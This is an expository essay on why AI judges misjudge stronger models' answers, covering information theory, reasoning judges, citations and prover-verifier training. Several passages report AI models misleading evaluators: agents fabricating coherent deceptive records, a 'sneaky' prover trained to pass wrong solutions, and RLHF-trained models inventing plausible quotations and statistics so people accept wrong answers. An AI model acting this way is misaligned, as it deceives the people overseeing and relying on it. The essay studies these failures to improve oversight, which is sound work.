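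That doesn't mean thinking will correct them in practice. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking a model to decrypt a message. The encrypted text may fully determine the original, but if the cipher is good, no computer could recover it in a reasonable time. A compute-limited judge may likewise need more computation than anyone can give it.

Mutual information ignores this cost, which is a real weakness of the theorem as a description of judges. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that includes it. They start from a set 𝒱 of the predictive models that an observer is actually able to use. The 𝒱-entropy of *Y* given *X* is the smallest average surprise that any model in the set can achieve when it predicts *Y* from *X*, where surprise is −log of the probability that the model gave to the true value:

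*H*𝒱(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in 𝒱 of E[−log *f*[*X*](*Y*)]

The usable information in *X* about *Y* is how much seeing *X* reduces this:

*I*𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *H*𝒱(*Y* | ∅) − *H*𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

Here ∅ means the observer sees nothing. If 𝒱 contains every possible model, the measure is ordinary mutual information. Suppose an army intercepts its enemy's encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, they contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted messages would, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. But the usable information is close to zero until somebody does. Computation can therefore create usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a more careful description, in which processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

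A judge can have a fact encoded in its parameters and still be unable to recall it, just as someone can have an encrypted message and be unable to read it. The theorem can therefore show that thinking won't help a judge, but it can't show that thinking will help.

Usable information also explains why a strong model can help with mathematics even if the judge doesn't trust it. Xu and colleagues point out that the measure is asymmetric, because some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A strong model that tells the judge the factors of 1591 are 43 and 37 adds no information in Shannon's sense, since 1591 already determines its factors. But it adds a great deal of information the judge can use, and the judge can check the answer by multiplying.

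### Claims that are not quite arbitrary

Very few of the claims a judge has to check are as arbitrary as birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones such as arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule. It also finds no statistical reason why pretraining should make models invent facts that tend to appear more than once in the training text, such as references to books and articles. A pharmacologist who had forgotten how often methotrexate is given could still suspect, from how the drug works, that daily doses are dangerous.

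Zhao and colleagues allow for this by letting some answers be likelier than others. The log *m* in the numerator of the bound then becomes *H*(*A* | *q*), the uncertainty about the answer before anyone consults the model:

Pr(*R* ≠ *A*) ≥ (*H*(*A* | *q*) − *I*(*A*; *P* | *q*) − log 2) / log *m*

If one answer is much more likely than the others, *H* is small and the model can do well by always guessing it. So the bound is weak for ordinary claims, and a judge with good general knowledge will usually do better than in the birthday example.

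A judge can be accurate on average and still make systematic mistakes. Suppose 90% of the tablets in a formulary are taken daily and 10% weekly, and the judge knows only this. If it always guesses "daily", it is right nine times in ten but wrong about every weekly drug, including methotrexate. General knowledge helps a judge with typical cases, but the serious errors are often in the exceptions.

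Many questions involve both kinds of difficulty. Zhao and colleagues write the answer as *A* = *f*(*q*, *K*), where *K* is the background knowledge the question needs and *f* is the reasoning that turns it into an answer. If the judge can see the doctor's order, working out the child's paracetamol dose requires only reasoning. Without the order, the judge must also remember the standard dose per kilogram. Thinking helps with the reasoning and with recalling whatever part of *K* the judge has stored.

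### Catching a contradiction

A judge can sometimes show that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so at least two were false, and anyone could see this without knowing the real date. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that detect invented facts by asking a model related questions and comparing its replies.

This is a good technique, but the judge found the contradiction by getting new input, two more answers from the strong model, rather than by thinking harder about the first date. The technique also fails if the strong model gives the same false date every time.

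Thinking longer should help a judge find a contradiction that is already in the record, but sometimes it doesn't. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents behaving deceptively, with Qwen-2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters as both judges and agents. Having the judge reason step by step did not consistently improve its verdicts, which the paper attributes to the agents' fabrications being coherent. Verdicts were much better when the judge only extracted individual facts from the record and a solver, a program that tests logical statements, derived the verdict from them. With this method, even the smallest judge was accurate about the largest agents. A solver adds no facts about the world, so the records probably already contained much of the evidence, which the judges had failed to put together.

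Other mistakes produce no contradiction. *Reasoning Court* (2025) describes a system in which a language model judges the work of two agents that search for evidence and answer a question. The judge was good at spotting explicit errors in reasoning, but it sometimes backed an agent whose reasoning was coherent but based on too little evidence. It also rarely overturned a wrong answer that both agents had given confidently.

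### Input that the judge can trust

The premise that nothing else supplies the missing facts describes a judge who has only the answer to work with, and few judges have to work that way. A doctor can open the package leaflet, and an AI judge can search the web. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, more thinking improved a model's answers when it could search but not when it couldn't.

The problem is harder when the judge's only source besides its own knowledge is the strong model. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions such a judge cannot tell a true report from an invented one. Suppose a model reports what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study may exist and the report may be accurate, or there may be no Dr Yamamoto. If the judge lacks the resources to look it up, it sees the same text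 in both cases and has to give the same verdict. Adding more judges who read the same text doesn't help. Training can't fix the problem either, because the model earns the same reward whether the report is true or invented.

In their experiments, they asked models from four open families how confident they were in their answers, and the models tended to be more confident when they were making things up. The chance that a true answer ranked above a false one by confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is guessing. A judge who knew about this pattern could reverse the ranking and score between 0.64 and 0.72, at least until developers trained the pattern away. Combining several features of the text never scored above 0.70, while a measure of how uncertain the model was about each word as it wrote scored 0.757. So the text did contain some evidence of fabrication, and the proof applies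 only where true and false answers look the same.

Giving a judge the fact isn't always enough either, because the judge may not believe it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines language models that grade answers against a reference answer. When the reference contradicted what a judge had stored, the judge tended to follow its own belief. The problem shrank when the reference agreed with the judge's belief, so the judges did understand the task.

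Any remedy for knowledge-bound errors therefore has to add input that the judge has good reason to trust. How much an input should change a verdict depends on how much more often it accompanies true answers than false ones. Suppose the ignorant judge from the table, whose strong model is right 80% of the time, gets a test that 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones pass. Of 100 answers, 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is about 92% likely to be right. The other 8 right answers and 14 wrong ones fail, so the judge should reject an answer that fails, since it is only about 36% likely to be right. The judge's accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the same as if it had recalled 30% of the facts. It catches 14 errors, compared with 6 for a judge that recalled those facts, but it also rejects 8 right answers.

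The judge needs no medical knowledge to use such a test, but it must know roughly how often false answers pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore let acceptance depend only on checks whose false-pass rate has a known upper limit, so that a persuasive argument can't change the verdict by itself. If a strong model learns to make its false answers pass as often as its true ones, the judge learns nothing from a pass, and the judge's best policy is again to accept everything.

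## What extra thinking has done for answers and for verdicts

The theorem limits how much thinking can help a judge, but experiments are needed to show how far below that limit judges usually are. The most thorough experiments test models that answer questions rather than models that judge answers. They are still relevant because a judge without documents has to check a claim against its own memory.

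### Longer thinking and factual answers

Zhao and colleagues tested their argument on 14 reasoning models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had no search tool or documents, and the researchers varied how long each one thought. Some models have a setting for low, medium or high effort, and others accept a budget of thinking tokens. With the open models, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop thinking, up to twelve times.

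The questions came from three sets. SimpleQA has questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. FACTS Parametric has queries like those people type into a search engine, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". FRAMES has questions that combine facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. The researchers told most models to answer only when they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Because a model could decline to answer, its share of right answers and its share of wrong ones could rise together.

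Longer thinking made little difference to accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, and its accuracy hardly moved on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 thought for nearly three times as long and gained less than two points. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing at high effort, although their reasoning more than doubled in length again. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than six points on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. At 256 tokens, they often ran out before they finished thinking. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

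The share of wrong answers changed much more. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rise was 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. The share fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 points for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

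Whether wrong answers rose or fell with more thinking, the change came mostly from how often the models answered at all. Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got wrong at one length of thinking but not at the other. In 95% of the cases where GPT-OSS-20B gave a new wrong answer at high effort, it had declined to answer at low effort. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an earlier mistake, it did so by declining rather than by finding the right answer. GPT-5 mini had a lot of room to answer more often, since at low effort it got 22% of the SimpleQA questions right and 41% wrong, and left the other 37% unanswered.

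A judge that can say "I'm not sure" may have the same problem. If it normally refers doubtful prescriptions to a pharmacist, longer thinking might lead it to rule on them itself. This extrapolates from answering to judging, since the experiment included no judges.

The models' reasoning gives some idea of how this happens. One question asked what year AAAI, a society for AI researchers, had honoured a particular man. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", but the date was wrong. Along the way it proposed checking the man's CV, which it had no way to do.

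Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They report that the eventual wrong answer first appears about 17% of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so 17% of it is more text than 46% of the low-effort reasoning. The model probably didn't settle on the wrong answer any sooner, but it went on for much longer afterwards, repeating the answer and inventing support for it.

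Taking 15 samples instead of one and choosing the most common answer reduced the share of wrong answers by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and about 5 points for o3-mini, while accuracy barely changed. About three-quarters of the mistakes that GPT-5 mini avoided on SimpleQA became "I don't know". A judge could use repeated sampling to find gaps in its knowledge. If its samples disagree about a dose, for example, it learns that it doesn't know the dose, but it still has to get the correct one from somewhere else.

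### The first few hundred tokens

All of these comparisons are between some thinking and more thinking. Going from almost no thinking to some helps far more. GPT-5 answered 20.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly with almost no reasoning and 41.4% with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. On FRAMES, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%.

Part of the FRAMES gain again comes from willingness to answer, because GPT-5 declined three-quarters of those questions when it couldn't reason. But on SimpleQA its wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9% as its right answers doubled, and greater willingness alone would have led to more mistakes. Thinking had helped GPT-5 in the same way on WikiProfile.

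For smaller models, the benefit of thinking depended on the questions. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 3.8% on SimpleQA without thinking and 3.3% with it. On FRAMES, thinking doubled its score from 8.3% to 17.0%. This is likely because the model had never stored most of SimpleQA's obscure facts but had stored some of the better-known ones that FRAMES combines. A judge that checks facts from memory should therefore probably think for a few hundred tokens and then stop.

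Extra thinking helps more when the model can use it to look up new facts. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which are hard even for someone with a search engine. One asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given that a 2023 article discusses its allegorical theme and that the article's author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

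### Judges with reasoning switched on and off

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on judges in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. (This is a different group from the Zhang, Foster and Sedoc of the conference schedule.) The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which can give a verdict either immediately or after reasoning. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so any difference in its verdicts comes from the reasoning. The judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one, and its choice is checked against the benchmark's correct one.

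The pairs, about 5,400 in all, came from three benchmarks. Half of JudgeBench is college-level knowledge questions in subjects like chemistry and law, and the rest is maths, code and reasoning puzzles. RewardBench covers chat, maths, code and safety. RewardBench 2 adds tests of factual errors and of following detailed instructions.

Reasoning helped overall, raising the 1.7B judge from 70.0% to 78.4% and the 8B judge from 82.2% to 87.9%, but it used roughly 19 and 6 times as many tokens, respectively. The gains were largest in maths and coding, where they also took the fewest extra tokens. Gains on safety and knowledge were small, and in some cases the judge did worse with reasoning.

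One of their examples is a maths problem that turned on how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The judge without reasoning preferred the answer with the fuller explanation, which had miscounted the contribution of 49. The judge with reasoning calculated 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the other answer. It had all the information it needed, so thinking could correct the error.

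The other example, from JudgeBench's knowledge questions, concerned testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The judge without reasoning picked the better answer, but seemingly by luck, since it rated both answers as accurate and preferred the better one for its detail and for committing to a single option. The judge with reasoning got the verdict wrong because it concluded that a different option was correct and marked the better answer down for not choosing it. Zhang and colleagues attribute failures like this to reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. This one looks at least as much like a false belief, which thinking only made the judge apply more consistently.

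When asked beforehand whether it needed to reason, the judge answered yes more than 99% of the time, so asking it was not a useful way to limit reasoning to the cases where it would help. A small separate model trained to make that choice did better. On data like the small model's training data, the judge using it matched or beat a judge that always reasoned, at about half the cost.

### What a rubric can do that thinking can't

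Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion the year before. They also used Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench with each pair of answers in both orders. They gave the judges without reasoning a rubric (a written list of what to look for) in one condition, and a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, in another.

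The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the two larger judges. The reasoning category consists of maths and code, and "chat hard" has pairs in which the worse answer is easy to mistake for the better one.

| Category | Judge | No thinking | Thinking | Rubric, no thinking | Reference answer, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.7B | 65.8 | 86.9 | 63.4 | 74.4 |
| Reasoning | 4B | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 | 85.7 |
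| Chat hard | 1.7B | 46.6 | 60.1 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| Chat hard | 4B | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 | 70.3 |
| Safety | 1.7B | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.5 | 67.9 |
| Safety | 4B | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 90.0 |

In maths and code, thinking removed about 62% of the 1.7B judge's errors and 83% of the 4B judge's, while the rubric had almost no effect. On safety, thinking removed none of the 1.7B judge's errors and about a fifth of the 4B judge's, while the rubric removed 45% and 71%.

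We would expect this if the judges' safety errors came from missing information. Whether a response to a risky request is acceptable depends on someone's policy about what to refuse, how firmly, and how to treat harmless requests that sound dangerous. The rubric states the details of that policy, which a judge can guess at but can't work out by thinking.

The rubric's advantage may be exaggerated, though. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench, and in some parts of the safety category the right response is always to refuse. A rubric written for one of those parts could nearly reveal the verdict. A judge also needs some ability to use the guidance it receives. The rubric lowered the 0.6B judge's safety score from 47.8% to 44.0%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

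The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that reasoning helps a lot in maths and code and only a little on safety. RewardBench has no knowledge category, so Jayarao and colleagues could not have found the weak spot that Zhang and colleagues did. They also report a much lower overhead for thinking, mostly under three times, but they count all computation, not just tokens. The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, since both used small Qwen3 judges and RewardBench.

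Thinking also made the judges harder to distract. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, the 4B judge gave consistent verdicts 83% of the time with thinking and 74% without. This helps when a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards.

### When the answers get better

In these tests the answers come from a fixed set of models, but a real judge has to keep up with strong models as they improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on answers from four older models that solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems at the first attempt. They then tested the judges on answers from five generally newer models that solved 42–50%. Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so the chance of guessing correctly was the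 same for the older and newer models.

Three judges were each trained in three ways, and all nine resulting judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on those answers raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The pattern was similar on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

These were maths problems, so the judges weren't missing any facts about the world. The stronger models' mistakes were presumably harder to spot. The generator–verifier gap can evidently widen without a knowledge gap, which suggests that missing facts don't explain every failure of judges to keep up.

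Retraining closes some of the gap, but only if somebody already knows which of the strong model's answers are right. The olympiad problems came with an answer key, but a new theorem or a new drug doesn't, so retraining runs into the same problem as judging.

The study may also show how much knowing the answer helps a judge. Judges scored up to 10.2 points higher on new answers to questions they had seen in training than on answers to unfamiliar questions. Singh and colleagues treat this as a failure to generalise, but the judges may instead have learned the correct answers during training and looked for them. The largest judge had the biggest drop on unfamiliar questions, as it would if it had memorised more.

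### Showing the judge the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only whether it saw the material the answer was supposed to respect. In one of their examples, someone asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The model retrieves three passages and replies that it can't tell from them. A judge that saw only this reply approved it all three times. When the same judge also saw the passages, it objected, because one of them gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

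The main comparison used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so chance is 0.5. Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document the choice of judge changed the score by at most 0.022, about a tenth of the gain from adding the document.

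All three authors work at the company Hosho, and their predictions did poorly. They derived them from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms keep themselves under control, and wrote them down as 83 testable clauses before running the experiments. Of the 81 clauses they tested, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the quantitative predictions failed. They report this openly, but they kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify when they were written. The measurements on LLM-AggreFact don't depend on the theory, and they use existing labels made by other people.

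A bigger reservation is that the task almost guarantees that the document helps. The label records whether the document supports the claim, so a judge that can't see the document can only guess from how plausible the claim sounds. The more interesting result is that about half of the error remained, with the judges' balanced error rate falling from 41–44% without the document to 20–23% with it. The judges made the remaining mistakes with the evidence in front of them, apart from any cases where the human label was wrong.

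In some settings, having the source hardly helped the judge. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy from 0.689 to 0.700. To fix this, Kumar and colleagues had the judge restate the source in its own words before giving a verdict. The restatements were mostly faithful, but accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665.

Another attempt to help the judge without showing it the source added a check for contradictions within the answer. On answers where people had marked the errors, the share of errors the judge found fell from 65% to 30%, and its false complaints fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per correct answer. Most of the errors contradicted the source, not the rest of the answer.

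On a set of short factual questions, the judge without the source had to rely on its own memory. It did worse when it saw the question along with the answer, rejecting 54% of correct answers, compared with 20% when it couldn't see the question. The most likely explanation is that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and mark down anything different, much as the reasoning judge seems to have done with the tuning fork. The finding was accidental, and the two prompts were also worded differently, so the question may not be the only cause.

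With no document, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per correct answer. This rose to 20.9 when it was given a document of similar length that belonged to a different question.

Bad verdicts also made answers worse when a model acted on them. In one test, a model wrote answers that had to satisfy requirements such as a word limit, a judge criticised them, and the model revised. The first answers met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the requirements, the revised answers met 70%, compared with 87% when the model was told to revise without feedback. That judge had unusually little information, since it hadn't seen the task either, but a judge that saw the user's request with the requirements removed did nearly as much harm.

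### How many wrong verdicts come from missing facts

The argument's first premise was that most of a judge's wrong verdicts are knowledge-bound. For maths and code, this is probably false, at least for judges like these. Thinking alone corrected well over half of the errors that Jayarao and colleagues counted there, and a better reasoner would presumably correct some of the rest. Where the judge has to check a claim against a document it hasn't seen, the premise holds for about half of the errors, judging by the share that supplying the document removed. On safety, the premise may well be true, if a policy counts as a fact and the rubrics didn't reveal too much.

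The evidence is thinnest on general knowledge, the domain that matters most for the argument. Reasoning did little to improve the judges' verdicts on those questions. The judges may have lacked the facts, but they may also have stored facts that they couldn't recall even after reasoning, or reasoning may have fixed some verdicts and spoiled others. If thinking corrects ten verdicts in a hundred and spoils eight, accuracy rises by only two points, even though ten of the original errors came from too little reasoning rather than missing facts.

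An experiment could separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by too little thinking. It would take the verdicts a judge gets wrong without thinking and retry each case with thinking, with the relevant fact, and with both. If thinking alone corrects an error, the judge already had the knowledge it needed. If the error remains after thinking but disappears with the fact, the judge lacked knowledge. If only the combination corrects it, the judge needed both. Jayarao and colleagues came closest to this, but they report results for rubrics and thinking separately, not together. Zhang and colleagues varied the thinking but supplied no facts, while Kumar and colleagues supplied facts but did not vary the thinking.

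Both studies of reasoning judges also only switched reasoning on or off, so neither measured how a judge's accuracy changes between, say, 300 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning. If judges resemble the models that answered SimpleQA, nearly all the benefit on factual questions comes early. On hard proofs, accuracy might keep improving for much longer.

The reasoning judges were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The judges that developers rely on are usually much larger and have stored many more facts, so missing knowledge should cause a smaller share of their errors on ordinary questions. But the strong models they judge are also larger, and people ask those models harder questions. The benchmarks here contain only questions that somebody could already answer, and a judge is most likely to lack the knowledge it needs on questions that nobody has answered.

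## Having the strong model explain itself and cite sources

The simplest way for a judge to get a fact it lacks is to ask the strong model. In consultancy, the formal version of this, one strong model argues for an answer and the judge may question it before deciding, much as a user might ask a chatbot whether it is sure.

Researchers run consultancies in two ways. When Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate, they had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right 50% of the time. In an open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers, so a judge who always agrees is right as often as the model is. The open version is closer to ordinary use, but it also sets a higher bar, because questioning the model is only worthwhile if it makes the judge more accurate than always agreeing would.

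A consultant can mislead a judge with a true fact. Suppose a patient asks why she should take methotrexate every day, and the model replies that the drug leaves the bloodstream within about a day, so she needs a dose each morning. The drug does leave the bloodstream that fast, but it stays inside cells much longer, which is why a weekly dose works and daily doses build up. A judge who didn't know this would probably find the explanation reassuring.

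### What an interested adviser can get across

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a listener can learn from an expert with aims of its own. It deals with what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that the expert can send freely and the listener can't verify.

Suppose a strong model's answer deserves a score between 0 and 100, every score is equally likely, and only the model knows the right one. The judge gives the score it thinks the answer deserves, but training has left the model aiming for 10 points more. If the judge believed the model's reports of an exact score, the model would add 10 to the right score, so the judge can't believe those reports.

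A cruder message can still be credible. Suppose the model reports only whether the score is below or above 30. The judge gives 15 for "below" and 65 for "above", the averages of the two ranges. A model whose answer deserves exactly 30 wants a score of 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two reports. It prefers "below" if its answer is worse and "above" if its answer is better, so it reports honestly. The judge's root-mean-square error falls from about 29 points to about 18. With a bias of 10 points, the model would not report honestly with any finer set of messages, and with a bias of 25 points or more the judge can't learn anything from its reports.

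A judge who can only accept or reject may be worse off. If the model aims for acceptance whether or not its answer is right, it will send whatever message gets the answer accepted, so the judge learns nothing from the message.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) covers an expert who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Suppose a drug trial's result can be anything from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent), all equally likely, and a model that aims to make the drug look good has the report. If the judge took silence to mean an average result of 3, a model with a 4 or a 5 would show the report. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so a model with a 3 would show it too. A model with a 2 would show it for the same reason, so silence would mean a 1. The judge therefore learns the result even though the model is biased.

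That conclusion depends on the judge knowing that the model has a report. Suppose the model has no report half the time, and the judge can't tell when. A model with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and pass for one that has nothing. In 100 cases, 50 would have no report and 20 would have a hidden bad one, so the judge's best estimate after silence is about 2.6, well above the true value of the hidden reports. A judge who knows less than the model usually can't tell whether the model has anything to report.

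An explanation without sources carries no guarantee that it is true. It may still help the judge by reminding it of something it knows or by contradicting something it knows. The judge has to take the rest on trust, and how reliable that is depends on the model's aims and competence.

A derivation that the judge can check step by step is better, because a wrong step can expose a wrong answer whatever the model's aims are. But this tests only the reasoning, not the premises. In "One 10 mg tablet a day, so 30 tablets a month", the arithmetic is correct even if the dose is wrong.

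A quotation can supply the premise the judge is missing. If the model quotes the package leaflet and the judge looks it up, the fact comes from the manufacturer and the regulator, and the model has only shown the judge where to find it. This is disclosure in Milgrom's sense, because the model can choose what to quote but can't forge a quotation without being caught. If nobody looks the quotation up, it is cheap talk again, and the judge is relying on the model's word.

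### What a citation establishes

A judge needs to know whether a cited source exists, supports the claim, and is reliable, and whether the model left out contrary evidence.

A program can usually check whether a cited source exists by opening the page and searching for the quoted words. Menick and colleagues at DeepMind built this check into an early system, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). They trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, to back its answers with passages copied word for word from web pages. Human raters found the response good and well supported for 80% of a set of questions people had typed into Google, and for 67% of a set of requests for simple explanations. When the model declined the third of the questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

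Support is harder to establish, because a real page can cover the right subject without backing the claim. Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, which splits a model's medical answer into separate statements and has a language model check each against the cited pages. They ran it on seven models, using 800 questions and about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better. An unsupported statement can also be true, so these figures aren't error rates. But they suggest a judge shouldn't treat the mere presence of a citation as evidence.

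A cited source can support a claim that is false, as Menick and colleagues found when they tested GopherCite on questions that invite popular misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues note the same limit in their own method, since checking a retrieved source doesn't show that the source is correct. For example, a forum post that recommends daily methotrexate would fully support a model that gave the same wrong answer.

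Citations help most when the judge lacks a fact but can still assess its source. Knowing that package leaflets are trustworthy about dosing covers thousands of drugs, and it is much easier than remembering the dosing interval of each one.

Contrary evidence is the hardest thing to check for, because a judge can't look up a source it has never heard of. Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a useless drug, and each had a one in ten chance of a favourable result by luck. The chance that at least one came out favourable is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. So a model that can pick which trial to cite will usually have a genuine favourable one to quote accurately. If the judge picked a trial at random, the useless drug would look effective only 10% of the time.

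The remedy is to make omissions visible. If a public registry lists ten completed trials and the model cites one, the judge can ask about the other nine and once again learn something from the model's silence. Without such a list, the judge needs someone else to look for what the model left out.

### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train models to give explanations that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a judge can follow it well enough to spot any mistakes.

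OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. OpenAI reported that they made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones.

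The alternative is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores them. Kirchner and colleagues wanted the game to end in two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Each round had two stages:

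- The researchers trained a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier provers.
- They trained the prover to play two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earned reward for solutions that were incorrect and convinced the verifier.

The sneaky prover's best forgeries go into the next verifier's training data, which should lower the rate at which false answers pass.

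Over the rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. Contractors judged the final helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the untrained model's, although the solutions were now right much more often. The contractors had played no part in the training, so solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this measurement came from a pilot with design flaws.

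The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training compute, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

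Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose a way to avoid the legibility tax. They first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it and train a second model, a translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model can check them. The solver therefore doesn't have to give up accuracy to be readable.

Neither method gives the judge facts. Kirchner and colleagues chose maths to study a gap in capability rather than information. Their training also relied on an answer key.

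### When training rewards being convincing

When developers have no answer key, they often train models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this makes models more accurate or only more persuasive.

The experiment had two tasks. In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The reading models learned from reward models, which predict human approval. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of this task, and another on the general preferences of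 users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students mostly wrote simple tests.

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, but people approved their answers more often and caught fewer of the wrong ones.

| Setup | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
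|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and students wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

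Before training, the reading model's errors were easy to spot. It would start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The evaluator had the passage to check against, but three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens closely. The programs also became harder to read after training, and they often passed every test the students wrote, even when they failed more of the full set of tests.

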